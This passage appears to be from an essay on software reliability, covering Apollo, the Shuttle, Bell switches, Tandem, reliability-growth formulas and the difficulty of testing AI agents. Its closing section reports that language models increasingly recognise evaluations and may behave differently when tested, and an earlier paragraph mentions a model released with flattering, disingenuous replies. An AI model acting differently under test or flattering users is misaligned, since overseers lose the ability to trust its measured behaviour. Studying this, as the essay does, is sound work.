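The phrase "software crisis" appears only once in the published proceedings, in a remark by the editors. Haigh credits its spread to a 1972 lecture by Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist who wanted to replace companies' large programming teams with a small elite of mathematically trained programmers. At the conference, a British participant, J. N. Buxton, said that 99 percent of computers worked "tolerably satisfactorily".

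Haigh's argument weakens claims about all software more than it weakens claims about operating systems. In the 1960s, "software" usually meant systems software, which was mostly what the participants were complaining about. Haigh also quotes complaints about late and disappointing systems software from 1961 and 1967, well before such complaints were useful to Dijkstra. So ordinary payroll and accounting programs may have been fine while operating systems had serious problems.

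Participants at the second NATO conference, near Rome in 1969, gave evidence on both sides. Buxton and Randell record that the British computer scientist Christopher Strachey objected to the view that all large projects fail, because some had been "quite astonishingly successful". But Aron, of IBM, had examined about a dozen projects and found only one that met its requirements on time, within budget and to the customer's satisfaction.

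Strachey and Aron could both be right, because a project can fail Aron's test and still produce a good system. SAGE, the American air defence system of the 1950s, was more than a year late, cost much more than expected and had less capacity than its designers had hoped, but a speaker at Rome still called it reasonably successful. Aron described an experiment in which one exceptional programmer, Harlan Mills, tried to do in six person-months a job that was expected to take an ordinary team 30 person-years. It took him about six person-years, twelve times his estimate. He still appeared to have done far better than an ordinary team would have, though interruptions and changing requirements made the comparison uncertain.

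### Apollo and the Space Shuttle

Aron's main example of success was Apollo. The programs on the spacecraft had about 40,000 lines, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Practicing Safe Software*. MIT tested them at six levels, from single modules up to the whole, before NASA rehearsed missions with astronauts and flight controllers. John Norton, an engineer at the contractor TRW, also read the code line by line and worked out which equations it was actually solving. Margaret Hamilton, who directed the programming, said Norton found more errors by reading than all the testing did.

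During the Apollo 11 landing in 1969, the computer sometimes ran out of time unexpectedly and raised an alarm. Landing took about 85% of its time, and another 15% or so went to signals from a radar that the landing did not need but mission planners had decided to leave on. The computer kept working because the programmers had designed it to drop less important tasks. The controllers knew what to do because they had wrongly aborted a simulated landing over a program alarm 11 days before launch, and had then written down a response to every alarm.

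The software on the ground needed many more people. Buxton and Randell record that the operation in Houston employed between 300 and 600 people over a period of years, including about 300 programmers at its largest. About 25 people only maintained a simulation of the system. Each mission required one or two months of rehearsal. Even so, during one real mission a module failed to release memory, and the system slowed down over several days. The ground system was reliable partly because staff could step in when the software failed, as they did here by spending eight to ten hours moving the work to a second computer by hand.

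Charles Fishman reported in *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) that about 260 people maintained the 420,000 lines of code for the Space Shuttle, which first flew in 1981. Their budget was roughly $35 million a year, and the last three versions of the software had one known error each. The group had about 1,600 lines per person, compared with more than 30,000 per programmer on the Multics team, though not all of the Shuttle's 260 people were programmers.

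Smithsonian magazine gives a similar record, with only one coding error reaching a flight between 1988 and the mid-1990s. It caused a message to appear twice. But in 1992 the Shuttle's computer failed to calculate an engine burn during a satellite rescue, and NASA had to use an answer from a computer on the ground. The programmers had mixed numbers of different precision, which had worked on every earlier rendezvous. The count excludes this failure, presumably because it was an error of design rather than coding.

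NASA waited until the next scheduled release, in 1993, to correct that fault. Programmers introduced a new fault for every few they repaired, so NASA left some harmless faults in place permanently and gave astronauts a list of them.

### Telephone switches and Tandem

Bell's electronic telephone switches of the 1960s ran a program of more than 220,000 instructions, about half of them for maintenance rather than for connecting calls. Each switch had two processors in case one failed. The designers wanted no more than two hours of downtime in 40 years. Ulrich, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, gave the Rome conference the results so far:

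| | Downtime | Per year | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 2 hours in 40 years | 3 minutes | 99.9994% |
| All switches since the first | 60 hours in 50 years | 72 minutes | 99.986% |
| Large switches, recent rate | 15 hours in 40 years | 22.5 minutes | 99.996% |
| Small switches, recent rate | 5 hours in 40 years | 7.5 minutes | 99.9986% |

The 50 years are the combined running time of all the switches. In that time, no switch had lost both processors at once, the failure the designers had worried about most. They had not adequately anticipated that a program might overwrite part of its memory with wrong data, which other programs would then use and spread. One remedy was to have the switch check whether it was finishing its tasks on time and, if it wasn't, reset more and more of itself. The corporation's chairman reportedly criticized the design of the last step, which cut off every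 call and restarted the switch from scratch.

So even these successful switches missed their first target by a factor of 24, and they got close to it only with experience. The record that Littlewood and Strigini cite, less than two hours in 40 years, came later.

The American company Tandem sold fault-tolerant computers to customers, such as banks, that needed uninterrupted service. Its systems kept a backup copy of each important process on another processor, ready to take over. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?* (1985), Jim Gray, who worked at Tandem, estimated that a conventional, well-run transaction system failed about every two weeks and took about 90 minutes to recover. Tandem's customers reported about one failure per system every eight years.

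Tandem achieved this with faults still in its software. Gray examined 132 software faults in one program and found that all but one disappeared when the program tried the operation again, because they depended on an unusual combination of timing and circumstances. A backup starting from a slightly different state would usually get past them. Gray's census of outages, published in 1990, found that the time between reported failures had risen to about 21 years by 1989. Hardware and maintenance had improved so much that software now caused 62% of the outages. Customers probably failed to report some outages, especially those caused by their own operators, so the true time between failures was somewhat shorter.

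### Three seconds a year

In the 1980s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set out to replace air traffic controllers' computers and displays. It required the new Advanced Automation System to be down for no more than three seconds a year, or 99.99999% availability. Bell's goal for its switches had allowed sixty times as much downtime.

The FAA restructured the programme in 1994 and cancelled parts of it. By then, according to the US General Accounting Office, the estimated cost had risen from $2.5 billion to $7.6 billion, and controllers faced delays of eight years or more for a system that would do much less than promised. The contractor, IBM, had also written the Shuttle's software, so a lack of skill is not a good explanation. The reliability target was only one cause. The General Accounting Office also blamed the FAA for failing to control changes to the requirements and to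 supervise the contractor properly.

### Conditions for success

The successful systems had narrow tasks that changed slowly. A telephone switch in 1969 connected calls much as its predecessors had, and it had to work with telephones whose basic design came from an exchange invented in 1889. Bell used the same program in every switch of a class and put local differences in data tables. The Shuttle's programmers worked from detailed specifications and made changes in scheduled releases. NASA also paid for hundreds of people to work on programs that did one job, and Tandem's customers paid for spare processors.

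Apollo fits this pattern less well. Its requirements grew from putting one spacecraft in orbit to a rendezvous around the moon, and NASA supplied them in English and formulae rather than as a precise specification. But many of the same people had worked together since the early 1960s, and they could leave out a module they had not managed to test. Brian Randell, one of the conference's editors, thought it mattered that they had rebuilt the system many times, with changes that were considerable but never revolutionary. He was more worried about projects in which software alone had to make a huge leap forward.

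The FAA had the money and an experienced contractor, so money was clearly not enough. It is harder to say which of the other conditions mattered most, because successful systems tended to have several of them at once. An airline could recreate some of these conditions for an AI agent that only handles refunds, by keeping the refund policy unchanged and testing each new version before release. The developer of a general assistant cannot do the same, because users keep finding new tasks for the assistant.

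## Why each gain in reliability costs more testing

Bell's telephone switches came close to their downtime target only after years in service, and IBM's customers waited until 1968 for a stable OS/360. The second premise of the comparison with AI is that such delays had general causes. One cause is statistical. When programmers test a large system on typical input and fix whatever fails, they find the common faults first. The remaining faults are rarer, so each gain in reliability takes more testing than the last. Even an excellent team would face this problem if its system started with many faults, some much rarer than others.

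### From one fault to many

Suppose a fault makes a program fail on a fraction *E* of its inputs, and testers choose inputs at random in the proportions in which they occur in real use, a method called operational testing. Each test misses the fault with probability 1 − *E*, so the fault goes undetected through *t* tests with probability (1 − *E*)^*t*, or about e^(−*Et*) when *E* is small. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 has a 37% chance of going undetected through 1,000 tests, but less than a 1% chance through 5,000.

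If every fault had that rate, the failure rate would fall by a factor of ten about every 2,300 tests, so each additional nine of reliability would take as much testing as the last.

In *Murphy’s law, the fitness of evolving species*, Brady, Anderson and Ball (1999) explained why large systems improve much more slowly than this. The faults in a large system cause failures at very different rates. After *t* tests, a fault with rate *E* adds an expected *E*e^(−*Et*) to the system's failure rate, which is the fault's own rate multiplied by the chance that it is still there. After 1,000 tests, a fault that affects one input in 100 contributes almost nothing, because testers have almost certainly found it. A fault that affects one input in 100,000 is probably still there but hardly ever causes a failure. A fault that affects one input in 1,000 contributes about 37 times as much as the rarer fault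 and about 800 times as much as the more common one. After 10,000 tests, the faults that matter most are those that affect about one input in 10,000.

The failure rate after *t* tests is therefore roughly 1/*t* multiplied by the number of faults whose rates are near 1/*t*. Suppose a system starts with about as many faults that affect between one input in 100 and one in 1,000 as faults that affect between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, and so on down the scale. Then that number stays the same as testing continues. If *F* is the failure rate of the whole system and *k* is a constant:

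*F* ≈ *k*/*t*

The number of faults with rates near *E* is proportional to 1/*E*. After an amount of testing *t*, their contributions to the total failure rate *F* add up to ∫ (*k*/*E*) · *E*e^(−*Et*) d*E* = *k*/*t*. The mean time to failure is 1/*F*, or *t*/*k*, so it grows only in proportion to the testing, and making failures ten times rarer takes ten times as many tests in total.

With *k* = 100, for example:

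| Reliability | Total tests | Extra tests for this nine | Faults repaired for this nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1,000 | | |
| 99% | 10,000 | 9,000 | 230 |
| 99.9% | 100,000 | 90,000 | 230 |
| 99.99% | 1,000,000 | 900,000 | 230 |

Programmers repair the same number of faults for each added nine of reliability, but testers need more tests to find each fault. They need about 39 tests per fault to raise reliability from 90% to 99%, and about 3,900 to raise it from 99.9% to 99.99%.

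The failure rate also has an upper limit that holds for any mixture of rates. If each failure leads to the repair of one fault, the number of failures so far cannot exceed *N*, the number of faults at the start. The failure rate only falls as programmers remove faults, so the expected number of failures in *t* tests is at least *F* × *t*, where *F* is the current failure rate. Therefore *F* cannot be more than *N*/*t*. A system that started with 100 faults should fail on no more than 1% of inputs after 10,000 tests.

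Brady and colleagues conclude that large systems stay near a limit of this kind, so testing improves them about as slowly as possible. This is the "Murphy's law" of their title. The algebra alone doesn't establish this, since a system whose faults all had the same rate would soon do far better than the limit. The conclusion depends on how widely fault rates vary in real software, which has to be measured.

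Bishop and Bloomfield published a similar result in 1996. Brady and colleagues, who had presented theirs at a seminar that May, learned of the other paper only when a referee pointed it out. They describe their proof as more general.

### Adams's data and a command system

The best-known data come from Edward Adams's 1984 study of faults in IBM's mainframe software. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that about a third of the faults in such large systems each caused a failure only once in about 5,000 years of running. A single customer would almost certainly never see a given fault of this kind, but it would appear about once a year among 5,000 machines running continuously.

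Repairing such a fault may not be worth the risk of introducing a new one. Brady and colleagues cite a correction from Adams in which every 100 repairs reduce the number of faults by only 85. If that is because the repairs introduce 15 new faults, then repairing a fault that causes a failure once in 5,000 years makes the system worse on average whenever each new fault causes failures more often than about once in 750 years. NASA made a similar judgement when it left harmless faults in the Shuttle's software.

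Brady and colleagues found that their formula fitted Adams's figures well for the rarer faults. Among the more common faults, the number of faults rose more steeply, by a factor of about three for each tenfold drop in rate. With a mixture like that, the overall failure rate falls in proportion to 1/√*t* instead of 1/*t*, so a tenfold gain in reliability takes a hundred times as much testing. The failure rate may therefore fall more slowly than *k*/*t* at first and approach the formula later.

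Littlewood and Strigini's own example looks like that early stage. They applied a statistical model to the failures of a command and control system during testing and estimated its mean time to failure after every ten failures:

| Failures so far | Total test time | Estimated mean time to failure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 | 289 | 22 |
| 70 | 16,186 | 438 | 37 |
| 100 | 42,015 | 776 | 54 |
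| 130 | 74,364 | 1,054 | about 70 |

Test time grew almost twelvefold, but mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Under the *k*/*t* formula, the ratio in the last column would have stayed constant, but it tripled. Mean time to failure grew slightly faster than the square root of test time. If that trend had continued, the next tenfold gain would have taken about 80 times as much testing.

These results come from one program, and the mean times are a model's estimates. Littlewood and Strigini say they consistently saw diminishing returns in their other work too, but they don't say that improvement was always this slow. Assuming that reliability grows in proportion to testing therefore seems reasonable for a large system that has already been tested a lot, but optimistic for a new one.

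### What the formula assumes

Brady and colleagues assume that testers recognise every failure, programmers trace it to the right fault, and the repair works without adding new faults. They also assume that nobody adds features in the meantime, which was not true of OS/360. The number of tests must be much larger than the number of faults but much smaller than the number of possible inputs. Nearly all large programs meet the last condition because they can accept far more inputs than anyone could try.

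Imperfect repairs don't change the result much. If 100 repairs remove 85 faults, the same argument holds with a slightly different constant. Brady and colleagues add that many developers rerun automatic tests after every change, so they quickly catch new faults that affect inputs already tested.

Changes in how people use a program matter more. Suppose a team runs all its tests on one tenth of a program. That tenth becomes as reliable as if the team had run ten times as many tests on the whole program, but the rest does not improve. The team sees rapid improvement and then very few failures. When a second tester takes over and tries other things, important faults turn up quickly, which Brady and colleagues had often seen in their own work. A test record is therefore weak evidence of how reliable the program will be for a customer who uses it differently. Brady and colleagues recommend having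 testers with different habits work at the same time, since each then finds faults more often than if they took turns.

Code that rarely runs adds about as much to a program's total failure rate as code that runs every time. If one part runs in only one test in 100, it gets a hundredth of the testing, so it is about 100 times as likely to fail when it does run. This offsets how rarely it runs. Reusing well-tested parts from older products helps, but most of the failures then come from the new code.

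All of this applies to testers who wait for random inputs to reveal faults. People who read the code, as John Norton did for Apollo, can find a rare fault before it causes a failure, and so can AI systems that search for faults deliberately.

### Showing that a system is reliable

Each extra nine of reliability takes more testing to demonstrate, as well as to achieve. Suppose an agent is exactly 99.99% reliable, failing on average one task in 10,000. The chance that it completes *n* independent tasks without a failure is 0.9999^*n*, or about e^(−*n*/10,000), which drops to 5% when *n* is about 30,000. So if an agent completes 30,000 tasks without a failure, its testers can have 95% confidence that it is at least 99.99% reliable.

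Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the number of clean trials needed for 95% confidence is about three (more exactly 2.996, the natural logarithm of 20) divided by the failure rate that the testers want to rule out. Showing 99% reliability takes about 300 clean trials, 99.9% takes 3,000 and 99.999% takes 300,000. For 99% confidence the three becomes 4.6, so ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes the 46,000 demands that Littlewood and Strigini require for a protection system.

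An agent that is exactly 99.99% reliable will fail this test 19 times out of 20. An agent must be 99.999% reliable to have a 74% chance of passing, so developers who want to demonstrate 99.99% reliability need to build an agent that is close to 99.999% reliable. Testers can allow one failure, but they then need about 47,000 trials. If the developers fix the fault that caused the failure, strictly speaking the trials must start again, because the earlier ones tested a different program.

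Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Someone who knows only that a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it a 50:50 chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To give it the same chance of running a billion hours without failing, that person would need to have already seen it do so for a billion. Prior knowledge can reduce the testing needed, but they calculate that someone who gives a program an even chance of a million failure-free hours after testing it for only 1,000 must have thought that chance was almost even before the test.

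Aircraft have reliability requirements far beyond what testing can show. Usually, each kind of catastrophic failure may happen at most once in a billion flight hours. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains that this limit comes from considering a whole fleet. A fleet of 100 aircraft might fly ten million hours over its life, and if its systems could fail catastrophically in 100 ways, each must be that rare for no such failure to be expected.

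In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers would have to wait to see one failure of a system that has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is about 114,000 years with ten copies running and 114 years with 10,000.

They also considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating from earlier repairs. Other researchers had recorded how the failure rates of six small programs fell as they removed faults one by one. If the first program's trend continued, 23 repairs would be enough to meet the requirement, but at ten inputs a second, the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years to appear.

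Butler and Finelli's limit is less severe for systems that don't have to run in real time. A flight control system takes in new data at least ten times a second, so a ten-hour flight includes at least 360,000 inputs. If a system with the same requirement received one input a day, and testers could try one every tenth of a second, the expected wait for a failure would be about 16 months. Butler and Finelli thought that few slow systems would be so quick to test, because slow systems usually do more work on each input and someone must check each answer.

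An AI agent that handles refunds is closer to the slow system. Its developers can run thousands of copies at once on recorded or simulated requests, so 30,000 trials need not take long. But if a person needs ten minutes to decide whether each refund was right, checking them all takes 5,000 hours, or nearly three years' work for one person. Adding another nine of reliability would require ten times as many trials, which would take that person nearly thirty years to check.

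A program that checks the answers costs less but can also make mistakes. If it misses half of all wrong refunds, 30,000 apparently clean trials support a claim of only 99.98% reliability. Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the question about 20 years later in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). They accept that cheap computing has made far more simulated testing possible, but think doubt then shifts to the simulation and to whatever checks the answers.

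Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at about one failure in 10,000. Engineers have used random testing to check a nuclear reactor's protection system to that level. Littlewood and Strigini say they never proposed a fixed limit of this kind, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford.

Duplication is not a sure way around the limit, because separately written programs may fail on the same inputs. Three programs that each fail once in 1,000 times would all fail together only once in a billion if their failures were independent, but Rushby reports that both experiments and theory rule this out as a safe assumption. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make the next one fail.

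Software can still be extremely reliable. Bell's switches reportedly met their downtime target eventually, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence came from many switches in service, after Bell had decided to rely on them.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work comes from his experience with self-driving cars, whose development he described to Patel as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only the first nine. Around 2014, he had an almost perfect drive in an early Waymo car and thought the technology was nearly ready. He thought his team added two or three more nines during his five years at Tesla.

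Gorman (2026), in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy*, makes the same claim about AI systems that write software. He says that going from 90% to 99% is as hard as reaching 90% was, as people who have worked on high-integrity software know. He adds that people who overlook this wrongly assume the last 10% will take about a tenth as long as the first 90% did.

Karpathy's rule that each nine takes equal work can hold alongside *k*/*t*, which requires ten times as much testing for each nine, because the first measures work and the second measures testing. In the table for *k* = 100, programmers made 230 repairs for every nine. Karpathy's rule follows from the formula if "work" means diagnosing and repairing failures, and excludes the testing needed to expose them.

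Developers can find failures at almost no cost when customers' use supplies the testing and that use keeps growing. If the total use of a product grows tenfold every year, the formula gives about one more nine of reliability a year. But four years of such growth would take a product from 100,000 users to a billion, and it would soon run out of new users. If use then stayed level, the next nine would take about ten years and the one after that about a hundred. When developers pay for each test, as self-driving car developers pay for test miles, the cost of each nine rises from the beginning.

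Agents can gain experience much faster than cars. Karpathy told Patel that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical. Patel pointed out that a coding agent writes constantly, so it would make a mistake much sooner than a person who makes it every seven years. That is bad for customers, but developers would also learn of the fault sooner. Karpathy replied that software engineering is in some ways the harder problem, because it covers many more tasks than driving.

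Neither Karpathy nor Gorman offers measurements, so equal work per nine is best treated as an experienced engineer's rule of thumb. Still, both this rule and the *k*/*t* formula explain why people with a working demonstration underestimate the remaining work. Under Gorman's rule, a team that reached 90% in one year needs three more years to reach 99.99%. Under the *k*/*t* formula, a team that reached 90% with 1,000 tests needs another 999,000 to reach 99.99%.

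Karpathy has changed his mind about agents since October 2025, when he said that they "just don't work". Within three months he was leaving about 80% of his coding to them, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, though he still warned people to watch them closely on code that mattered. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 he said he had hardly typed a line of code since December. By the time of the talk recorded in his *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, he could not remember when he had last corrected an agent, but he still called agents "fallible and stochastic". He gave the example of an agent that matched customers' payments to their accounts by email address, although people often pay with a different address from the one on their account.

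Karpathy does not appear to have withdrawn the claim about nines, and he can change his mind about agents without doing so, because an agent can do most of a programmer's work under supervision and still be several nines short of the reliability it needs to work alone. His forecast of a decade, which he based on general intuition, has held up less well, since the agents he had dismissed became useful to him within about two months. He also now has a professional stake in the subject. He joined Anthropic in May 2026 to help start a team that uses Claude to speed up research on training, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026).

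### Faults and repairs in a trained model

The *k*/*t* formula applies only to faults that programmers can count and remove one at a time. A trained model has no faulty lines of code, but its developers could treat each group of similar inputs on which it fails as a fault, each with its own rate. Deciding where a group ends is difficult. If a travel agent program books the wrong flight for "Friday AM", the fault could cover just that phrase, abbreviations in general, or anything to do with times of day.

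This could help the developers. If they train the model on a few examples and it then handles abbreviations of every kind, fixing that one failure has removed many faults, including some that no tester had found. The failure rate could then fall faster than *k*/*t*.

Reliability could also grow more slowly, or fall. Further training adjusts numbers that the model uses for many other tasks, so it may cause failures on requests that the model used to handle correctly. The limit of *N*/*t* holds only if the failure rate never rises, and retraining doesn't guarantee that. Littlewood and Strigini worried about this even for ordinary programs, because there is no limit to how much damage a bad repair can do. They saw no way to be confident in a repair except to run the repaired program for a long time without the repair causing a failure.

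The rule of three is less affected, because it does not depend on what is inside the system. It applies to a trained model as well as to a telephone switch, as long as the model stays fixed during the trials. A company that releases a new version every two months would need 30,000 trials without a failure for each version to keep supporting a claim of 99.99% reliability.

The trials must also be independent and typical of real use. Running the same 300 tasks 100 times each gives 30,000 trials, but if success depends mainly on the task, a perfect score supports a claim of only about 99% reliability on new tasks. An airline testing a refund agent can avoid this problem by using a fresh sample of last month's requests.

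## What can be tested in an AI system

Thirty thousand clean trials support a claim about a refund agent only if testers can recognise a wrong answer and the agent behaves in the trials as it will in use. Bell could largely assume both when testing a telephone switch, but AI developers cannot always do so. People usually argue that AI is harder to test than systems software because the two differ in specification, repeatability, coverage and behaviour under test. Some of these differences are much more serious than others.

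### A right answer to compare with

A test compares what a system did with what it should have done. This is easy for file systems, which store and retrieve a computer's files. The standard for Unix-like systems requires that once a program has written bytes to a file, any read of that part of the file must return the same bytes until someone changes them. A tester can write a short program that stores random data, reads it back and compares the two, then leave it running overnight.

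The instruction "be a helpful assistant" allows no such comparison. Murphy and Underwood, in *Unsolved Problems in MLOps*, give the example of a stored test that asks how many legs humans have and expects the answer "two". A newer model replies that most people have two, but some have one or none because of accident, illness or a congenital difference. The reply is correct, but the test flags it as a deviation.

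Developers therefore need a more flexible way to judge the answers, and they often use another language model. Murphy and Underwood report that a conference audience was audibly surprised in 2025 when Brendan Burns of Microsoft described this practice. Microsoft was checking new models in Azure, its cloud service, by having other models grade them and seeing whether enough employees had clicked "thumbs up". A grading model can also run all night, but it may make the same mistakes as the model it grades, much as separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs.

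User approval is easy to collect, but it only measures whether people liked an answer. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, released a model whose replies it later described as "overly supportive, but disingenuous". According to Murphy and Underwood, one of several causes was that user feedback had favoured this behaviour in the short term.

How much of a problem this is depends more on the job than on the technology. A tester can compare a refund decision with the airline's written policy, and can run a program that an agent has written to see if it works. Conventional programs don't always have a right answer either, since nobody has a list of the correct results for a search engine. For a refund agent, then, the difference is one of degree. For a general assistant it is close to a difference of kind, because a good answer depends on who is asking and why, and no document could list the good answers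 in advance. (Nobody could write such a document for a human assistant either.)

### What developers' specifications settle

Developers have tried to narrow this gap by publishing descriptions of how their models should behave. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. The Model Spec gives OpenAI's rules priority over instructions from a company building a product on the model, and gives that company's instructions priority over the user's. Both documents also list a few things the model must never do, such as helping someone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people.

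Testers can check an agent against rules like these. If a passenger tells the refund agent to ignore the airline's limit, the ranking determines whose instruction the agent should follow. But much of the rest calls for judgement. For example, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes a clause of Anthropic's constitution under which the model should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it. The same clause includes the advice that it is "prudent to behave as if the consequences may be real".

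Testers can check the first part of the clause even without a right answer, by giving the model the same task twice, once with signs of a test and once without, and comparing what it does. "Prudent" is harder to test. If an agent stops halfway through a booking to ask a question, one tester may call that prudent and another unhelpful, and the constitution does not settle which is right.

### The same request twice

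A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it produces a probability for every possible token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same request should always get the same answer, but in practice the answers often differ.

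The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most of a model's numbers with a fixed number of significant digits, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010.

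A graphics chip does thousands of calculations in parallel, and they finish at unpredictable times. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025 by the AI developer Thinking Machines Lab, shows that this is not the main reason the order varied, although many engineers had assumed it was. When the company repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the results were identical to the last digit.

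A user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together in a batch. The software divides up the sums differently for small and large batches, which changes the order of the additions.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a large open model 1,000 times, at a temperature of zero, to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

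These differences can matter when a model reasons at length before answering. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences early on can grow into different chains of reasoning and change the model's accuracy. Changing the batch size, or the number or type of chips, can be enough to cause this. Two laboratories could therefore run the same test on the same model and get different scores.

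Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the calculations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26, or about 60% longer. The company had done little to optimise the new code, so the slowdown should shrink. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running models, built on this work.

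Most products use temperatures above zero, so much of the variation is deliberate, but it means that routine testing requires more runs. After changing a conventional program, a programmer can usually run each test once to see whether it still passes. But if a change to an agent reduces its success rate on some task from 95% to 90%, testers need to run the task about 430 times on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level.

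Customers who use a model over the internet also can't be sure they are testing the same system each time. Murphy and Underwood point out that the "GPT-4o" answering a question at 16:18 may differ from the one answering at 18:16, because the company may have changed the model, its standing instructions or its safety controls in between. Careful version numbering would solve this, as it did long ago for ordinary software.

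AI systems and systems software differ only slightly in repeatability. Almost all the software faults that Gray examined at Tandem disappeared when the program tried again, and Linux faults that depend on timing often go unnoticed for years. Developers can make a model's output repeatable, which takes extra resources but is easier than it was for Tandem's engineers. Repeatable output isn't necessarily predictable, though, since an agent could still misread "Friday AM" the same way every time.

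### Coverage

Programmers usually test a conventional program in pieces. A unit test checks one small part, such as the function that calculates the days left before a flight. Other tools measure coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests have run. If no test has run a line, the testers have no evidence that it works and know to look there next.

A language model has no equivalent of the parts of an operating system that can be tested separately. Nobody can isolate and test the parameters that handle refunds, because the same parameters are also used for many other tasks. Measuring the share of parameters that a test uses doesn't help either. In the simplest designs, every request uses nearly all of them, so a single greeting would give almost complete coverage. Many large models use only some blocks of parameters for each token, but these blocks take shape during training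 and nobody assigns them to subjects, so a tester who finds an unused block can't look up what it is for.

Choosing what to test is also harder without source code. Even simple programs have too many possible inputs to try them all. There are about 18 billion billion ways to pair two ordinary 32-bit whole numbers, so a tester checking a billion additions a second would need nearly 600 years. Programmers can get by with far fewer tests because they can see from the code which inputs the program treats alike. If a refund program sends every claim above $500 to a supervisor, tests at $499, $500 and $501 catch most errors in the limit. A model given the same rule in English might handle those three claims correctly but fail to apply the rule when a passenger mentions a funeral, and a tester could not tell from the model's numbers that such claims need testing.

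This is a difference of kind, but it may not matter much, because coverage was never strong evidence of reliability. Testing a binary search on a few short lists is enough to run every line, so such tests would have achieved 100% coverage of the version in Java's library, which contained a bug for nine years. Operational testing, which gives the most direct evidence of reliability, doesn't use the source code. Programmers can still write unit tests for the conventional parts of an agent, such as a block on refunds above a certain amount.

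### Testing from the outside

An engineer who has worked on large conventional systems could fairly reply that none of this is new. Nobody understands a whole operating system, so its testers mostly treat it as a black box, giving it inputs and counting the failures. Microsoft relied on crash reports to find faults in Vista that automatic checks had missed. Engineers sometimes spend weeks on a fault they cannot reproduce, and they never explain some faults. Large systems also lack complete specifications, but Miller's group could test the Unix utilities without them. On this view, developers can use much the same methods to measure how often a model fails, without first understanding how it works inside.

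Models have some advantages for testing. Developers can start thousands of identical copies at the same point in a conversation, change one word in each and see what happens. Bell couldn't do that with a telephone switch carrying live calls. If each simulated refund request costs one cent, a million cost $10,000.

This is a good reply for tasks where a program can judge the result. Otherwise people have to check the answers, which costs far more than running the trials. Checking by computer also takes a lot of computing power. Murphy and Underwood expect that the computing power needed to judge an answer while a model writes it would be proportional to the power the model uses to write it.

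Engineers' usual methods for live services may not transfer easily to AI. An engineer can check that a conventional service is working by sending it a standard request and looking for the expected response. Engineers can introduce a new version safely by giving it a small share of the traffic and increasing that share if nothing goes wrong. But a model's behaviour depends heavily on what its users do, which changes over time, so engineers may have to watch a new version for longer than their release schedule allows. Companies also often run several models at once, and these can affect one another, which leaves no stable baseline for comparison.

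Part of the problem is neglect, though. Murphy and Underwood cite a 2024 survey in which half of the practitioners said they did not monitor how well their models performed in use. Such teams could learn a lot from ordinary engineering practice before they reach the limits of black-box testing.

### Models that recognise a test

Black-box testing relies on a system behaving the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. Conventional software can violate this assumption. In 2015, regulators found that software in Volkswagen's diesel cars used signs such as the position of the steering wheel to detect an emissions test, and reduced pollution only during the test. People had designed that software to behave differently in tests, but a language model can come to do so as a result of training, without anyone intending it.

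A model's ability to recognise a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, appears to be increasing. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026), which describes the testing of GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in that model than in the earlier GPT-6 Astra. According to the trade publication Forkast, Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of GPT-6 Astra's samples when the model was set to reason at length.

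The two models performed about equally well on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, interprets this as a decline because he expects such tests to become more misleading over time. He may be right, but greater awareness of being tested isn't enough to show that the scores are too high.

Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's awareness of being tested influences what it does. An investigator reviews transcripts of simulated situations, using tools that read the model's internal states. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the awareness is connected to a specific choice the model made. cheema reports that 43% of transcripts reached that level for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5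 and 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the effect. Awareness could have made a choice better or worse than the model's usual behaviour, by a little or a lot.

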